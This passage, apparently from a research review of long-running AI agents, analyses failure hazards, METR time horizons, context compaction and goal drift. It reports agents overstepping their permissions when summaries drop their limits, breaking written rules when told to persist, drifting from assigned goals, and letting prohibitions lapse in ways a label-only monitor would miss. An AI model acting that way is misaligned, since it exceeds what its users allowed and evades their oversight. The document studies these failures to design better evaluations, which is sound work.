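After ten steps the agents look almost identical. A tester would need about 21,000 ten-step runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 100-step runs, about 50 of each would be enough.

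A tester who ran only agent B, for ten steps, and assumed a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.896^10, or 33%, over 100 steps. The true rate is 13%, but the prediction is still an upper limit if hazards never fall. Under that condition, an agent that fails half of its ten-step runs could complete at most 0.1% of 100-step runs. A short test can therefore show that an agent is unfit for long work, provided that hazards don't fall, but it can't show that an agent is fit.

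### METR's time horizon

Most of the evidence on whether hazards rise or fall comes from METR's data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports how long skilled professionals took to complete a set of tasks and how often AI agents succeeded at the same ones. For each agent, the paper fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human working time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The paper found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

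The pace has since increased. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also scores each task as a whole, so longer horizons show that agents make fewer fatal mistakes or repair more of them, but not whether quality falls during a task.

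METR excludes tasks that split into separate pieces. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but an agent that worked through all 1,000 in one run could do worse on the last hundred than on the first.

The figures for individual models are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). The trend across models is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons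 by a factor of 2.3.

### The half-life proposal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time. This is the constant-error baseline with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

success rate on a task of t minutes = 0.5^(t / half-life)

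Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task.

Ord compared a constant hazard model with METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, which is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Ord considered the two figures close enough, given the noise in the results. Exponential curves also seemed to fit about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord didn't compare them formally.

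People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. They may be better at correcting failed subtasks. Or the curve may combine people of different ability, since the most able make up more of the successes on long tasks.

Ord abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

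success rate = e^(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the estimates of k are around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and every model's is significantly below 1. The choice of k makes a large difference at the extremes, even for two agents with the same 50% horizon of one hour:

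| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Nobody currently knows which horizon estimates are right. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

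### How a mix of tasks hides a rising hazard

A falling hazard across many tasks doesn't mean that agents get more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent attempts 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and on both kinds it is more likely to fail in the second half than in the first:

| | Attempts | Fail in first half | Still going | Fail in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 500 | 50 (10%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
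| Hard tasks | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 550 | 180 (33%) |

The overall failure rate falls from 45% to 33% because most of the hard tasks have already failed by the halfway point. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the original proposal.

METR's tasks vary greatly in difficulty for AI, even when they take people the same amount of time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six of METR's usual runs.

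Human time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The hazard per human minute would therefore seem to fall steeply over that range, regardless of what happens within a run.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises within every task, however precisely researchers measure it. Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. Write Z for a task's difficulty and H(t) for the hazard that builds up over t minutes, so that the chance of success is e^(−Z × H(t)). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is that number squared, or e^(−2 × Z × H(t)). One run would have the same chance on a task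 long enough to double H(t). If hazards follow the Weibull formula, that task is longer by a factor of

2^(1/k)

Researchers can plot two success rates against task length: how often a single run succeeds, and how often both runs in a pair succeed. They can then compare the task lengths at which the two curves reach the same success rate. If the length for single runs is twice the length for pairs, the hazard (the risk of failing at each point, given no failure so far) is constant. A ratio above 2 means the hazard falls as the task goes on, and a ratio below 2 means it rises. For a Weibull shape parameter of k = 0.6, the ratio would be 3.2.

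In METR's public data, no model showed a statistically clear fall in hazard by this test. The hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in the older data release, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched in different batches. Runs launched together might agree because of a shared technical fault. The newer release is less clear. The hazard appeared to rise for nine of ten strong models when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually completed and timed.

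These results are a good reason to drop the claim that hazards fall, but they don't show that hazards rise. The method assumes that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. It also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but long tasks may be harder from the first minute. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow.

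### Tools, repairs and summaries

An agent gets information from outside its own text. If it writes a faulty function, a test may fail at the next step and reveal the error. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in agents' time horizons partly to agents getting better at adapting to their mistakes.

Repairing mistakes makes agents more reliable, but it can also hide a decline. Suppose tests catch 90% of the mistakes that agents A and B make, and the agents repair every one caught. The success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90% for agent A and from 13% to 82% for agent B. Agent B still makes mistakes three times as often at the end as at the start, but a tester who looks only at finished tasks would find the two agents fairly similar. Tests also miss many kinds of mistake. For example, a program's tests can all pass even though the agent edited a file the user told it to leave alone.

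Average curves can also suggest a gradual decline that no single run shows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. It reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. If such breakdowns come at random times, the average over many runs declines smoothly. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the context was, which is evidence against attention dilution as the cause.

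Long runs also exceed the model's context. Most agent software deals with this by having a model summarise the history and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine and notes that many systems compact the history long before the context is full. A summary removes old mistakes and shortens the text, but it may also leave out instructions.

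*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents overstep their permissions when a summary replaces their full history. Agents received a legitimate task that gave them an opportunity to do so. No model overstepped when it had the full history or a summary that kept the limits on what it could do. When the summary omitted those limits, agents overstepped in 87% of cases. The danger therefore comes from losing the instructions, not from summarising itself. The researchers decided what each summary left out and used domains where violations were common, so the 87% doesn't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

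Benchmarks may miss this problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no method of compaction consistently beat the ordinary one, in which the agent summarises its own history, even when the software saved the full history to a file. It also points out that in real sessions, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation. An agent that forgets what a benchmark task requires can often find it again in the files it is working on, but it may have no way to recover a user's passing remark.

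### Goal drift and broken rules

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to their assigned goal. Four models from 2024 managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in companies that suit the goal falls below the share in an undisturbed run. If an agent normally puts 80% into low-emission companies but only 60% under pressure from emails and news articles, its drift is 0.2.

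In the hardest version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then switch to reducing emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, but it drifted slightly, failing to sell some of the old ones.

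To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. A history of meaningless strings is also much more unusual than a history of buying the wrong shares.

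Newer models drift far less by themselves. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison, every model showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, and most inherited some of the drift. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the share-trading tests.

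All the newer models would have passed a 30-step test that starts with an empty history. The takeover test shows how they would behave if something went wrong, much like the inserted-error experiments. But all the takeovers in the pressure test began from the same GPT-4o mini run, so it isn't clear how much the results depend on that run.

An agent that has followed its instructions perfectly can still fail when they change late in a run. In another test by the same researchers, each model pursued profit for 15 steps as instructed, and then the researchers told it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

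Agents keep following some kinds of rules longer than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents three requirements and five prohibitions during a software debugging session. In three of the four models with detailed results, compliance with the prohibitions fell as the conversation grew, while compliance with the requirements held. One requirement, to begin each reply with a status label, stayed near 100% compliance throughout. The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length.

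A likely reason is that each labelled reply gives the agent an example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no such example in the text. Requirements can weaken too, though, as McMillan's coding agent shows. *Governance Decay* (2026) also reports that agents break more prohibitions in long runs, but attributes this to summaries that delete the prohibitions, while Gamage attributes it to attention dilution. Both explanations could be right, since an agent can neglect a rule that is still in its context as well as lose one that a summary has deleted. A monitor that checks only for required labels could therefore report perfect compliance while the agent was breaking prohibitions.

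Instructions meant to keep an agent working can also lead it to break rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a written rule. Telling them to persist until they finished raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% in three open models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. This isn't a decline over the course of a trajectory, but long tasks give agents more chances to encounter a rule that prevents them from finishing, and developers are most likely to add instructions to persist when tasks are long.

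### A test that shows where quality falls

A better test would use one long session of many small jobs, such as fixing 200 unrelated bugs in a program. The table gives rough estimates of what the main parts of this test would require. For parts meant to detect a difference, these amounts give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

| Part of the test | What it should detect | Approximate cost |
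|---|---|---|
| Jobs in shuffled order | Decline that isn't due to harder jobs | 200 jobs with hidden tests, or five weeks' work at an hour each |
| Repeated runs, scored by position | Error rate of 1% in the first 50 jobs and 2% in the last 50 | 140 runs, or 28,000 jobs |
| One project at four lengths | Whether the hazard rises within a task | 375 steps per set of runs, instead of 200 |
| Restarts from four histories | A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% | 1,700 restarts, reading about 86 million tokens |
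| Safety checks early and late | Violations in 2% of early checks and 6% of late ones | 75,000 jobs from scratch, or far fewer from saved runs |

Shuffling the jobs for each run separates a bug's difficulty from its position, because every bug comes early in some runs and late in others. Failures at the same late positions across different bugs are therefore evidence of decline rather than of hard bugs, which the agent would fail to fix wherever they came. The 140 runs allow for mistakes that come in clusters of three; about 46 would be enough if mistakes were independent. METR already launches about 1,000 runs in a typical evaluation, which takes one to two weeks, though most of its runs are probably much shorter than 200 jobs. The repeated runs would also show how consistent the errors are, which error-incoherence measures.

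To test how an agent copes with a project in which each step builds on the last, researchers could follow Zhao's suggestion and use the first 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps of the same project as four separate tasks. They can't test this with a set of unrelated bugs. The main difficulty with Zhao's approach is finding a project with a meaningful, testable result at each of those points.

To score an agent's work by its position in the run, a program would test a copy of the files after every job without showing the agent the result. It should record mistakes and repairs separately, since an agent may make more mistakes late in a run but still fix them. Some runs will stop early, so the analysis of each step has to count only the runs still going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with a statistical model that gives every step its own baseline hazard and estimates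 how much other factors raise or lower it.

Broken rules are harder to score automatically. *HINTBench* (2026) gives a judge model the numbered steps of a trajectory and has it identify the steps where the agent broke a constraint. Because judges can miss more errors in some parts of a long text than in others, researchers should also plant known violations at several positions and measure how many the judge finds at each. This requires some extra judging but no extra agent runs.

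Restarting an agent from saved states would separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, as in the proposed test with edited copies of a single response. Researchers would save the agent's state after 10 jobs and after 190, prepare a correct and a flawed version of each history, and have the agent do the same next job from all four. The flawed histories should come from many runs and contain the agent's own mistakes at about the rate it normally makes them.

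An agent's mistake can remain in its files as well as in its context. Faulty files would make the next job harder for reasons unrelated to the model's context, so every restart should begin with the same working files. The tools also have to be rerun after every correction so that the results in each history match the edits. This work would probably cost more than the computing. The token estimate assumes histories of 100,000 tokens each, but software can store and reuse most of the calculation for a history.

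A fifth version would replace the long correct history with the agent's own summary. This would need about 430 more restarts. Researchers could also check, without any agent runs, which of the user's instructions remain in each summary.

Safety checks should give the agent the same opportunity to break a rule early in some runs, such as at job 10, and late in others, such as at job 190. Some checks should test prohibitions, because those seem to weaken most, and some should use jobs that the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. Each run should contain only one check, since refusing once might remind the agent of the rule or reveal that it is being tested.

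Nearly all the work in a run started from scratch goes into reaching job 190. Researchers can avoid repeating that work by making three copies of each of the 140 saved runs and giving each copy one late check. Copies of the same run are likely to behave alike, so they provide less information than the same number of separate runs. Even if 300 independent late checks found no violations, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent breaks the rule less than about 1% of the time.
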